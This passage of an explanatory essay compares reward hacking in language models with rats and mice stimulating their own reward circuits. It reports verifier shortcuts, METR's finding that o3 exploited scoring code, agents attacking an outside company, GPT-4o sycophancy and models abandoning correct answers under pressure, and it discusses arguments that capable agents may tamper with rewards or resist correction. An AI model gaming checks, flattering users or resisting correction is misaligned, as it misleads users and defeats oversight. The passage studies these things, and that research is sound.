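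Moya and colleagues call this self-reinforcing effect hack bias. They identify another influence, which depends on what the network has learned. The change that makes accepted answers more likely than rejected ones may also favor copying over applying the rule, or the reverse. In their simulations with a simpler learner, correctness improved when hacks initially made up 10% of accepted answers, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell throughout at 50%.

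### Why an audit can separate them and more reward cannot

Two customers could use this same verifier, one wanting the rule applied and the other wanting the hint copied. The verifier would give the same rewards for both, so training would produce the same model and the same records. A program that looks for hacking in those records would have to reach the same conclusion for both customers, so it would be wrong about one. More rewards would not help, because they would be equally consistent with what each customer wants.

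Moya and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any accepted answer and any method of judging it from the training record, some standard of correctness consistent with the verifier makes the method wrong at least half the time. They also prove that no correction based only on this record can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers. This result covers penalties on changes to the policy, if those penalties are computed only from the policy and the verifier.

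An audit checks the whole answer. A single label marking a copied hint as wrong shows that the customer did not want copies. In the researchers' method, the trainer audits some of the accepted answers and estimates which change to the model's parameters would make hacks more likely. It removes the part of that change that would alter the acceptance rate, then moves the parameters in the opposite direction. Every accepted answer is either correct or a hack, so if the acceptance rate stays the same and hacks become less frequent, correct answers must become more frequent.

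The model ended with 97.2% correct answers when the trainer audited every accepted answer. When the trainer audited each accepted answer with probability one in four, the model ended with 95.2% correct answers, and the average number of labels used per run fell from 293 to 72. A simpler version that did not protect the acceptance rate did about as well in the end but improved more slowly.

The proof assumes that the observer knows only what is in the training record. An engineer who read a few answers would soon notice the copying, but reading them would count as an audit. The experiment made audits unusually easy because a program could label every answer perfectly. In most real tasks, a perfect audit that easy would replace the verifier.

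### Listing the trains instead of finding the rule

Larger models have found a similar shortcut without a planted hint. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models descriptions of trains, some going east and some west, and asked for a logical rule that explains the direction, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The verifier applied the rule to the same trains and checked that every direction was correct. An answer that lists the direction of each train ("train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east") passes this check, although it contains no rule.

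To catch answers that listed trains by name instead of stating a rule, the researchers renamed the trains and ran the check again, since only a real rule still works after the renaming.

| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 tasks | Hardest tasks solved with a real rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 3% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 83 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 8% |
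| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 1% |

None of the eight models that Helff and colleagues classed as trained without RLVR took shortcuts, even though most failed nearly all the hardest tasks. Some RLVR-trained models didn't either. OLMo-3.1 had the same kind of training as OLMo-3 but more of it, which suggests that the shortcut can appear late. Some of the lists were disguised. GPT-5, for example, once wrote an apparent rule whose conditions named individual cars.

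OpenAI has not published how it trained its models, so Helff and colleagues had to presume which ones were trained with RLVR. Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the ordinary check as its reward and the other with the renamed check. When the ordinary check was the reward, the model's scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept climbing while the renamed score leveled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. When the renamed check was the reward, the gap stayed near zero. This is only one run of each kind on one type of puzzle, but it shows that a small change to a verifier can remove a shortcut.

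### Leaks in an ordinary test suite

Zhang's experiment used errors already present in the tests for MBPP, a public set of short Python problems with about three tests each. Another project, MBPP+, added about 105 tests per problem. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on 250 problems, using the original tests as the reward in five runs and the added tests in five matching runs. Zhang fixed the main predictions and the margin for a meaningful difference before collecting the data.

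About 15% of the programs that earned a reward from the original tests failed the extra ones. But models trained with the extra tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher on new problems, with a 90% interval of −0.42 to 0.74, well inside the margin of 1.5 points. Rewarding the faulty programs mainly inflated the training score, which was 8.37 points higher under the original tests.

The extra tests are sometimes wrong too. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that had passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and judged about 48% to be wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as extra tests that rejected correct code or used inputs the problem did not allow. The estimate fell from 69% as the review became more careful. For two other small models, the shares were 45% and 63%.

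Auditing 16 sample programs per problem from the untrained model was enough to show which problems had tests that accepted incorrect programs. On the flagged problems, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others. Repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 problems would remove about half of the false positives.

Training did not increase the share of false positives. The untrained models already wrote most of the same wrong outputs, and the weak tests kept accepting them. Runs twice as long on two of the three models showed no increase either, though there was too little data to rule it out for one of the models. Zhang does not claim that this holds for larger models or longer tasks.

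### Why some errors spread and others fade

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) propose in *Wrong the Same Way* that the results differ with the number of prompts on which the same wrong answer is accepted. A network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so rewarding a wrong answer on one prompt makes it more likely on others, and rejecting it makes it less likely.

Let V be the share of all answers that pass, and u the share of prompts that accept a particular wrong answer. After the trainer subtracts the average reward, the wrong answer gets 1 − V where a prompt accepts it and −V where a prompt rejects it. If the model is equally likely to give this answer on every prompt, and each prompt affects the others equally, the average push is

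u × (1 − V) − (1 − u) × V = u − V

| Prompts that accept the wrong answer | Pass rate | Push |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | +0.30 |
| 10% | 60% | −0.50 |
| 90% | 95% | −0.05 |

A wrong answer therefore spreads if it is widely accepted and fades if it is rarely accepted. It can also spread early in training and fade later, when the pass rate is higher. Real models don't meet the simplifying conditions, so Li and colleagues weight each prompt by how likely the model is to give the wrong answer to it and how strongly the prompts affect one another.

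One experiment trained a tiny network on 64 single-digit multiplications. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer, so its error rate was always the same. Only the number of problems sharing the same wrong answer varied. At the start, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. After training, that share was 2.5% when each problem had a different wrong answer and 16% when all 64 shared one. Accuracy was 97.4% in the first case and 84.0% in the second. When each problem had its own parameters, sharing the wrong answer made almost no difference.

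The rise to 16% is within the margin of error, but at a higher learning rate the increase was large and appeared in all ten runs. At the highest learning rates, even wrong answers that only one problem accepted became more common, so whether problems share a wrong answer isn't the only factor.

The explanation fits the experiments above, though none tested it directly. Copying the hint earned a reward on every prompt in the digit task, and listing the trains passes on every train problem, but a wrong program for one coding problem will rarely pass the tests for another. If Li and colleagues are right, engineers should first repair the errors that a model makes in the same way across many prompts. In their experiment, two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to accuracies up to 38 points apart.

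### What a proof checker can guarantee

A proof checker has far fewer gaps than a test suite. A program can pass three tests and fail on a fourth input, but a proof about all whole numbers must cover every one. Unless the checker itself has a bug, an invalid proof earns a reward of 0, however convincing it looks.

AlphaProof, a DeepMind system described in *Nature* in 2025, learned to write Lean proofs with this kind of reward. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad it proved three of the six problems, including the hardest. Together with a separate geometry system, it reached the score of a silver medalist. A system can't learn from a problem if every attempt earns a reward of 0, so for hard problems AlphaProof also trained on many variations of the problem, some of which it could prove.

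A proof checker can't detect when a formal statement differs from what the person meant. Suppose someone wants a theorem about every number between 3 and 5 but writes the conditions as "n is greater than 5 and less than 3". No number meets both conditions, so the theorem is true whatever its conclusion. A short proof that the conditions contradict each other earns a reward of 1, even though the checker is working correctly. Lean's conventions can cause subtler errors. For the natural numbers, which have no negatives, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, so a formula copied from a textbook may mean something different.

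People translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand. For training, AlphaProof used a language model to translate a very large number of problems, and some translations were bound to be wrong. A wrong translation matters less in training, where proving the mistranslated statement is still valid practice, than when someone wants the answer to a particular question.

### The goals a fixed program can reward

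A verifier's errors come from whoever wrote it, not from learned false associations like those some reward models formed with words for minority groups. The errors stay the same while the policy trains, so engineers can look for them and list them beforehand. Fixing an error also helps with later models. All three of Zhang's models produced some of the same wrong outputs, and better tests would reject those outputs from any model.

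A fixed rule can also go out of date, as the caribou's did. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied programs that allow or block requests to use a tool. Leaving one important rule out of the verifier's copy of such a program changed the copy's decision in about 10% of 124,416 possible situations.

The same researchers tested training a model to give good explanations rather than right answers. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why a program had allowed or blocked a request. Because they could run the program on every possible situation, they could compute exactly which facts had decided each case. The model's explanations started with a true score of 0.731.

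| What the reward checked | Final reward | Final true score |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly which facts decided the case | – | 0.871 |
| Whether the answer said "allow" or "block" correctly | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| Whether the cited facts were enough to settle the case | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Whether the cited facts included the deciding ones | 0.974 | 0.692 |

The model already gave the right decision nearly every time, so a reward for the decision alone was soon the same for every answer, and the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps. When the reward checked only whether the cited facts were enough, or only whether they included the deciding ones, the model cited more facts than it needed, much as policies trained on rubrics pad their answers. One explanation cited eight facts where three had decided the case. Arunkumar and colleagues found that the "enough facts" check did some damage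 in all ten repeated runs, though the amount varied.

A model may also learn goals that go beyond what the verifier checks. Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025) concerns models that learned to exploit their rewards in the kind of training used for real products. Both Zhang and Li et al. cite its finding that this habit can generalize into broader misalignment, meaning unwanted behavior outside the tasks where the model learned to cheat. Zhang's own experiment does not test this, because the wrong programs there look like honest attempts, and Zhang thinks the misalignment result depends on the model cheating. Agents that tamper with the tests are a more obvious case of cheating.

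Many goals, such as giving kind advice or apologizing sincerely, can't be checked by a program. Innate circuits have the same limit, and on Byrnes's account the brain gets around it with learned predictors. Engineers who want to reward kindness or honesty also have to use a learned evaluator, whose errors are harder to list than a test suite's.

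## Whether the learner can reach its own reward, in rats and in software agents

The models that copied a hint or listed the trains got unearned rewards through what they wrote, and they had no way to change the verifier. A learner that can act on whatever produces its reward has a more direct route to a high score. In the early 1950s, two researchers in Montreal gave rats such a route.

James Olds implanted an electrode in a rat's brain and used a hand-held button to send quarter-second bursts of current through it while the rat explored an open area. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), he noticed that the rat kept returning to the place where it had received the last shock. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, reported that the current worked as a reward.

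### Rats with a pedal

*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes a setup in which a rat stepped on a pedal to get an electric current in its brain lasting up to half a second. To get more, it had to let go and press again. When the pedal did nothing, rats pressed it about 25 times in the first hour, because it was in front of the only opening in the box, and then about five times an hour or less. With the current on, their rate depended on where the electrode was.

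| Site of the electrode | Presses per hour |
|---|---|
| Part of the midbrain | Up to 7,000 |
| Back of the hypothalamus | About 5,000 |
| Preoptic area, just in front of the hypothalamus | Up to about 3,000 |
| Front of the hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
| Front of the forebrain | About 200 |

In an early survey of 76 brain sites, rats repeatedly stimulated themselves at 36 and avoided the current at 11. Stimulation at the other 29 had no effect on motivation.

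A high rate of pressing might only mean that the current made rats restless, so Olds also tested what they would do to get it. Rats learned a maze with a pedal at the end almost as quickly as other rats learned it for food. Their first run each day took more than 100 seconds on the first day, about 50 on the second, 30 on the third and 12 on the fourth. They made these runs before receiving any current that day, so they must have run faster because they remembered it from earlier days.

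In another test, a rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever, then had to cross an electrified grid to get three more stimulations at a lever on the other side. Well-fed rats endured much more painful shocks to reach the lever than rats that hadn't eaten for 24 hours would endure to reach food. Rats also gave up sleep. One pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate.

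Stimulation did not have this effect at every site. A rat with an electrode in the septal area, part of the forebrain, pressed the lever about 1,000 times a day whether it had access for one hour or all 24. Olds saw no such satiation with electrodes in the hypothalamus.

At some sites, how much rats pressed for the current depended on the state of the body, as it did with the salt lever. Hungry rats pressed more at some of them. One castrated rat with an electrode in the striatum stopped pressing when its testosterone fell and started again after testosterone injections. Olds compared 16 rats and found that at sites where hunger raised the rate of pressing, testosterone lowered it, and vice versa. He concluded that the brain has partly separate reward systems for food and sex.

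The results are hard to explain with any theory in which all reward is the reduction of a need, including the homeostatic formula if it is applied that broadly. The current didn't feed the rats, and at some rewarding sites it made them eat more, which suggests that it increased their hunger. Olds noted that one electrode might be activating both drive cells and neighboring reward cells. The current from his electrodes fired cells at least half a millimeter away, so he couldn't tell which cells produced the reward.

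### Mice that switch on their own dopamine neurons

Researchers can now target only a mouse's dopamine neurons by giving them a light-sensitive protein and running an optical fiber into its brain. The mouse can then press a lever to turn on the light. Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013), in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, found that mice with no earlier training learned to press for the light alone. Their pressing did not slow the way pressing for food does as a mouse gets full. When the team changed the number of presses required for each stimulation, the mice adjusted their pace, which suggests they were aiming for a particular rate of stimulation rather than as much as possible.

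Pascoli, Python and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioned accumbal dopamine transients forecast individual preference for drug versus natural rewards*, let mice that were not short of food choose between this kind of stimulation and a drop of fat solution. A different cue signaled each reward, and a sensor measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens.

| Artificial reward | Mice | Preferred fat | No clear preference | Preferred the artificial reward |
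|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two bursts of light | 68 | 27 | 28 | 13 |
| Cocaine | 49 | 22 | – | 27 |

Only 19% of the mice preferred the short stimulation to fat, although it acted directly on neurons thought to carry reward signals. Lengthening it from 2 bursts to 30 in 27 of these mice switched the preference of 14 from fat to stimulation, while 7 had already preferred stimulation and 6 still preferred fat. The dopamine released by the cue before the stimulation predicted which mice would choose it, but the dopamine released by the stimulation itself did not.

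A leading theory of addiction predicts that the light should become more attractive with every use. An ordinary reward produces no error once the learner expects it, but light or a drug that forces dopamine up seems to produce a positive error every time, so the value of the cue should keep growing:

new value = old value + learning rate × error

With a learning rate of 0.1 and an ordinary reward of 1, the value levels off at 1. If the error is stuck at 1, the value reaches 50 after 500 trials and keeps rising.

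Pascoli and colleagues tested this by giving 29 mice at least 500 more trials with the short stimulation over about a month. The light still triggered dopamine release each time, but the response to the cue did not grow. Mice without a clear preference shifted slightly toward fat. These results count against the simplest version of the theory, at least for a weak artificial reward.

### Pressing on despite shocks

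In a separate test, the mice worked for the long stimulation, and every third stimulation came with a mild electric shock to the feet. Of 124 mice, 52 kept pressing and 72 largely stopped. *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock* (2026) reports the same split. A smaller share of mice seems to have persisted for cocaine. *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum is associated with punishment-resistance compulsive-like* reports that 8 of 35 kept taking it when every third infusion brought a shock. The two shares, 42% and 23%, aren't strictly comparable because the shocks and the training differed.

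Fewer mice persisted when they had another option. Pascoli's team took 27 mice that all preferred the long light stimulation and offered them fat as an alternative. Once the stimulation carried a risk of shock, 18 of them switched to fat. In those mice, the cue for the light triggered less dopamine release than before, but the response to the light itself didn't change. In the 9 mice that stayed with the light, the dopamine response to the cue remained high.

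The mice that persist therefore seem to be worse at lowering the value of whatever leads to the reward, and don't seem to get a bigger reward. Earlier experiments traced some of the difference to connections from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, to the striatum. When researchers strengthened these connections in mice that had stopped because of the shocks, the mice started pressing again.

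Company can be a stronger alternative to drugs than fat is. In *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (Venniro and colleagues, 2018), rats could press one lever for an infusion of heroin or methamphetamine and another for time with a second rat. The rats overwhelmingly chose company, even those that met the researchers' criteria for addiction. More of them chose the drug when the researchers delayed the company or punished the rats for choosing it. How a rat behaves alone in a box with a pedal is therefore a poor guide to how it would behave in a colony.

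### The skull as insulation

A wild rat can affect its dopamine neurons only indirectly. Its actions change the world, those changes affect its senses, and innate circuits turn the sensory signals into reward. Olds's rats could skip these steps because he had run wires through their skulls into their brains and connected the wires to a lever they could press.

Chemicals can reach a rat's reward circuit more easily than its paws can, because the brain has to take in oxygen, sugar and hormones from the blood, and some other molecules can enter too. Cocaine stops neurons from taking back the dopamine they release. Nicotine excites dopamine neurons, and opioids suppress cells that inhibit those neurons. Dopamine may not fully explain why opioids are rewarding, since rats keep taking heroin after researchers block dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens.

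Unlike refined sugar or the gull chicks' striped rod, a drug such as cocaine can produce a reward without resembling anything an animal needs. Sugar produces its reward through the tongue, where taste detectors respond to the kind of input they evolved for.

Two American surveys estimated how many drug users become dependent. *Comparative Epidemiology of Dependence on Tobacco, Alcohol, Controlled Substances, and Inhalants* (Anthony, Warner and Kessler, 1994) counted the people who had ever been dependent by the time of the interview. *Probability and predictors of transition from first use to dependence* (Lopez-Quintero and colleagues, 2011) estimated the lifetime risk of dependence.

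| Drug | Anthony and colleagues | Lopez-Quintero and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco or nicotine | 32% | 68% |
| Heroin | 23% | – |
| Cocaine | 17% | 21% |
| Alcohol | 15% | 23% |
| Cannabis | 9% | 9% |

For every drug except nicotine, most users did not become dependent. These rates of dependence may not apply to people who have never tried the drugs, who could be more or less vulnerable.

### Why people turn down a reward

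Many people refuse addictive drugs, even though taking them would be highly rewarding. Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* explains that the reward function responds to a drug only after someone takes it, but people decide beforehand, when they imagine taking it. The learned value function evaluates that plan and gives it a low value because of what the person associates with addiction, such as a relative who lost a job.

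In an invented example, someone's value for taking a drug is −2, the drug would deliver a reward of 10, and the learning rate is 0.3. As long as the person refuses, the value stays at −2. After one dose it becomes

−2 + 0.3 × (10 − (−2)) = 1.6

and the same person now finds the idea attractive. Real learning isn't this simple, as the mice with 500 extra trials show, but the example explains why refusing the first dose can be easier than refusing the second.

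A learner that understands its situation can avoid experiences that would change what it wants. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration" and gives his own avoidance of cigarettes as an example. Some people go further and take a medicine that makes a drug less rewarding.

People who want something in the future have a general reason to resist changes to their desires. Byrnes imagines a man in the middle of a long and successful campaign to prevent nuclear war. Someone offers him a psychedelic drug that would leave him at peace with the world as it is. He will refuse, because accepting would end the campaign. Byrnes regards this as a strong tendency rather than a law, since people often welcome changes in their desires as they get older.

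Refusing a reward therefore protects whatever the learner already wants, good or bad. This is reassuring when a person avoids heroin, but an engineer might not want a software agent to avoid training meant to correct it.

### When the reward runs on a computer

A software agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Its reward is often the output of a program, and that program may run on a machine the agent can use. The normal route from an action to a reward looks like this:

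action → state of the world → evidence → scorer → reward

The evidence is whatever the scorer looks at, such as a file or a test result. An agent tampers when its action affects one of the later links directly, rather than through the state of the world that the engineers care about.

| What the action changes | In a software agent | In an animal |
|---|---|---|
| State of the world | The program now works | The animal has eaten |
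| Evidence | A false record of the result | A sweetener with no calories |
| Scorer | A changed scoring program | A drug that makes a salt-replete rat crave salt |
| Reward | A changed score | Current to the hypothalamus |

The first row shows the behavior the designer wants. The animal column is only a rough match, because a drug that induces salt appetite changes the body's signals but not the innate rule.

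*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) analyzes such diagrams formally. An agent that plans to maximize its reward has an incentive to change anything on a path from its actions to the reward, including the scorer if it is on such a path.

One proposal would remove the agent's incentive to change its scorer by changing how the agent judges its plans. Suppose the scorer gives 1 point for each task solved, and the agent has three steps. It can solve three tasks, or it can use the first step to make the scorer give 100 points a step and then do nothing.

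| Plan | Total under the scorer in force at each step | Total under the present scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Solve three tasks | 3 | 3 |
| Change the scorer, then do nothing | 200 | 0 |

An agent prefers to tamper with its scorer if it judges plans by adding up the scores the scorer will give at the time. It sees no benefit in tampering if it judges the whole imagined future with its present scorer, as a person might judge a drug by their present values rather than by how they would feel after taking it.

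The remedy gives an agent a reason to stop engineers from correcting a mistake in its scorer, if the agent foresees that the change will make it pursue a different score. Everitt and colleagues describe another agent that lacks this reason because it plans as though its present score will always guide it. That agent may start projects it later abandons. Applying the present scorer also doesn't stop an agent from falsifying its observations, so they suggest scoring the agent's best estimate of the world instead.

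### Would a capable agent tamper?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently capable agent would probably interfere with how its reward is provided. They imagine a box that displays a number for how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent's reward could be the number on the box or the number the camera sees, and both theories fit everything the agent has seen. They predict different rewards only if something comes between the box and the camera.

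A good planner would want to know which theory is right, and testing them might take little effort. If its reward depends on what the camera sees, the best plan is to control what the camera sees and prevent anyone from interfering. Cohen and colleagues warn that the consequences could be catastrophic, because an agent could always do more to make its reward slightly more secure.

The argument assumes that the agent plans for reward as such, has no strong initial preference for the theory its designers intended, and has enough power to act on what it learns. People meet the last condition, since they know which chemicals reach their reward circuits and can often buy them. Many still refuse them, so understanding where reward comes from does not by itself make a learner want it. Alex Turner has similarly argued that reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it and need not become what the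 learner wants.

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes argues that continued learning keeps pushing a value function to match the actual reward more closely, including the reward's mistakes. He also argues that if an agent's current desires favor editing its own reward function, correcting its values after the edit is too late.

Training can also make tampering a habit even if the learner doesn't understand where reward comes from. Suppose a trainer samples eight attempts at a hard task, and seven fail honestly while one tampers with the scorer and earns a reward of 1. The average reward is 1/8, so training reinforces the tampering attempt by the difference, 7/8. On an easier task where six attempts succeed, one fails and one tampers, the average is 7/8 and the difference is only 1/8. Training therefore reinforces tampering most on tasks where honest attempts rarely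 succeed. As with Olds's rats, the behavior has to happen once by chance or experiment before reward can strengthen it.

### How often agents do it

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, reports how often OpenAI's o3, released that April, got a high score by exploiting the scoring code or subverting the task. This happened in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at a set of AI research tasks, including every attempt at one of them, and in 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%) at a broader set of mostly software tasks.

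METR suggested that the gap might arise because the model could see the whole scoring function in the research tasks and usually could not in the others. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove this explanation. The counts cover only the cases METR caught, and they include exploiting weak scoring as well as interfering with the scoring. Models have also changed a great deal since then.

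Nobody was training o3 on these scores, so the behavior could not have earned it any reward at the time. The behavior more likely came from a habit learned in earlier training, or from o3 treating the task as a request for a high score. Each press of the pedal, by contrast, rewards the rat.

OpenAI agents attacked an outside company during a test, and METR reported in August 2026 that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

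### Insulation that someone has to build

A rat grows a skull that shields its reward circuits, but a software agent has only the barriers that engineers build. Engineers can run the scorer on a separate machine, give the agent no permission to change anything there, and copy over only the finished work. They can also withhold the scoring code and check whether the agent altered anything it should not have.

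Each barrier restricts abilities that make the agent useful. A programming agent needs to run tests, read error messages and install software, and any of these may give it a way to reach its reward that nobody considered. Byrnes points out that modifying an AI system's code is much easier than brain surgery. An agent with access to its own training setup could change how quickly it learns, which no animal can do to itself with any precision.

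Engineers can inspect and rebuild the barrier that keeps a software agent from its own reward. But if a drug can reach the brain's reward circuits, the whole species is vulnerable to it, and evolution will not remove that vulnerability within anyone's lifetime.

Even a perfect barrier between a learner and its scorer would not improve the score itself. Moya's hint-copying model, Gao's overoptimized policies and the policies that padded their answers to satisfy a rubric all went wrong without access to their scorers.

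Human raters are harder to isolate from the learner than a reward program is. They have to read an answer to judge it, so the answer can always influence them, for example through flattery.

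## Repairing a faulty signal in GPT-4o and in human drinkers

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the language model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please people at the expense of the truth sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and explained what had happened in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 29) and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2).

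### What changed in GPT-4o's reward

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on a weighted mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

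Suppose, for example, that a frank answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.2 on signals that favor agreement, while a flattering answer scores 0.4 and 0.9. Two separate changes each move a quarter of the total weight from the main signal to the others.

| Changes made | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Either one | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.65 |

An engineer who tested either change alone would find that the frank answer scored higher. OpenAI did not publish its weights or an experiment that isolated the thumbs data, so outsiders cannot tell how much that signal contributed.

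According to the first account, too much attention to short-term feedback was also a cause. Someone who asks whether to quit their job may give an enthusiastic answer a thumbs-up and regret quitting a month later, after the rating has gone into the training data.

### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's standard pre-launch tests looked good, but none measured sycophancy. The company also gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their thumbs ratings, preferences between answers and ChatGPT use. Like the added reward, these measures go up when answers please people, so the trial was unlikely to expose an error common to both.

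Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update because users who tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Neither step repaired the reward signal used to train the faulty version.

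OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process. It said that behavior problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a launch even when user trials went well. It also promised to rely more on hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes. It planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight in user feedback, but did not explain how it would measure that satisfaction.

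### How 2026 models respond to pressure

Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, tested how long models hold a correct position against a user who keeps disputing it. Another language model plays the user and writes each objection in response to the last answer, for up to 25 turns. Half of the 200 opening questions assume something false, and the other half assume a stereotype. A model counts as giving in when it states the user's assumption as a general truth in its own voice.

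| Model | False claims, within 5 turns | False claims, within 25 turns | Stereotypes, within 5 turns | Stereotypes, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The figures for false claims include the 2% to 8% of questions that the model got wrong from the start. Claude Sonnet 5 also served as the judge, so its own results may be biased. A person who labeled 100 of the turns agreed with its verdicts 88% of the time. Few real users would argue for 25 turns, so the 25-turn figures describe a stress test. But rates of 25% to 51% within five turns are high enough to matter in ordinary use.

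In one conversation, the user insisted that stoplights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal and still held to this at turn 9, but it gave in at turn 12. In its reasoning, the model had described agreement as a lie and planned to add a correction, but it left the correction out of its answer. Among the models whose reasoning the researchers could read, the correct position still appeared in that reasoning in 50% to 89% of the analyzed cases where the model gave in. More factual knowledge would probably not have prevented these failures.

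According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), Anthropic's automated audit scores unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition from 1 to 10, with lower scores better. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 over about 4,000 test conversations, and Opus 5 averaged 1.77. The audit and the pressure test measure different things, so a low score on the audit doesn't guarantee a low rate on the pressure test. Neither set of results covers GPT-4o, so they can't show how much models have improved since April 2025.

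Sycophancy can also come from a reward that has nothing to do with pleasing people. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained a model to exploit a reward for writing code. The model also became more sycophantic, although nothing in its training rewarded that. Removing thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from a reward may therefore not be enough to prevent sycophancy.

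### Goblins

A harmless case shows that a habit can be hard to remove even after its cause is gone. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets that the company checked, this reward tended to score an answer higher if it mentioned goblins or gremlins.

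The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate in other responses. During training, these mentions increased by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the Nerdy instructions as in answers written with them. Some of the model's answers then became training examples for later models, which reinforced the habit.

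OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then, the company had already begun training GPT-5.5, which mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had that personality. OpenAI added an instruction to its programming tool, Codex, to suppress these mentions, and published a command that lets users remove the instruction.

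### Retraining the reward model

When the reward comes from a reward model, engineers can repair it in a loop.

1. Train the policy against the current reward model.
2. Look for answers that score well but are bad.
3. Have the trained policy write new pairs of answers for people to compare.
4. Retrain the reward model on these comparisons, usually together with the old ones.
5. Train the policy again, and return to step 2.

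The third step uses the current policy because a reward model can score answers wrongly when they differ from those it learned from, as Gao's proxies probably did with length. Suppose an answer's quality depends only on its length, and the reward model can represent this relationship only as a straight line.

| Length in words | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 6 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 6 |

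If the original policy writes answers of 100 to 200 words, the reward model learns that every extra 100 words adds 3 points. It therefore predicts a score of 18 for a 500-word answer whose true score is 6. A million more comparisons between short answers would not correct this error, but comparisons between answers of 400 and 500 words would, because raters prefer the shorter ones.

Ackermann and colleagues make this argument formally. Unless the reward model can represent people's preferences exactly, the version that best fits the first policy's answers is generally not the one that best fits a later policy's, even with unlimited data. They demonstrated this with a very small reward model and a policy that picks points on a plane. The true reward rose at first and then fell. When they refitted the reward model to the region the policy had reached and continued training, the policy came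 close to the best possible result in three rounds. But in a summarization task, refitting every 25,000 training samples gave worse results than refitting every 100,000, probably because the policy's value function had to start again each time.

The length example also shows how old failures can return. A reward model trained only on the 400- and 500-word answers would learn to score shorter answers higher at every length, so it would score 100 words above 300. Keeping the old comparisons in the training data prevents this only if the reward model is flexible enough to fit them, since the straight line that best fits all five lengths is flat.

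Wolf and colleagues got the best results by keeping every old comparison, but most of the benefit seems to have come from having more data. When they mixed old and new comparisons while keeping the total number constant, the result was only slightly better than with the newest comparisons alone. Their finding therefore isn't strong evidence that the reward models had been forgetting old failures.

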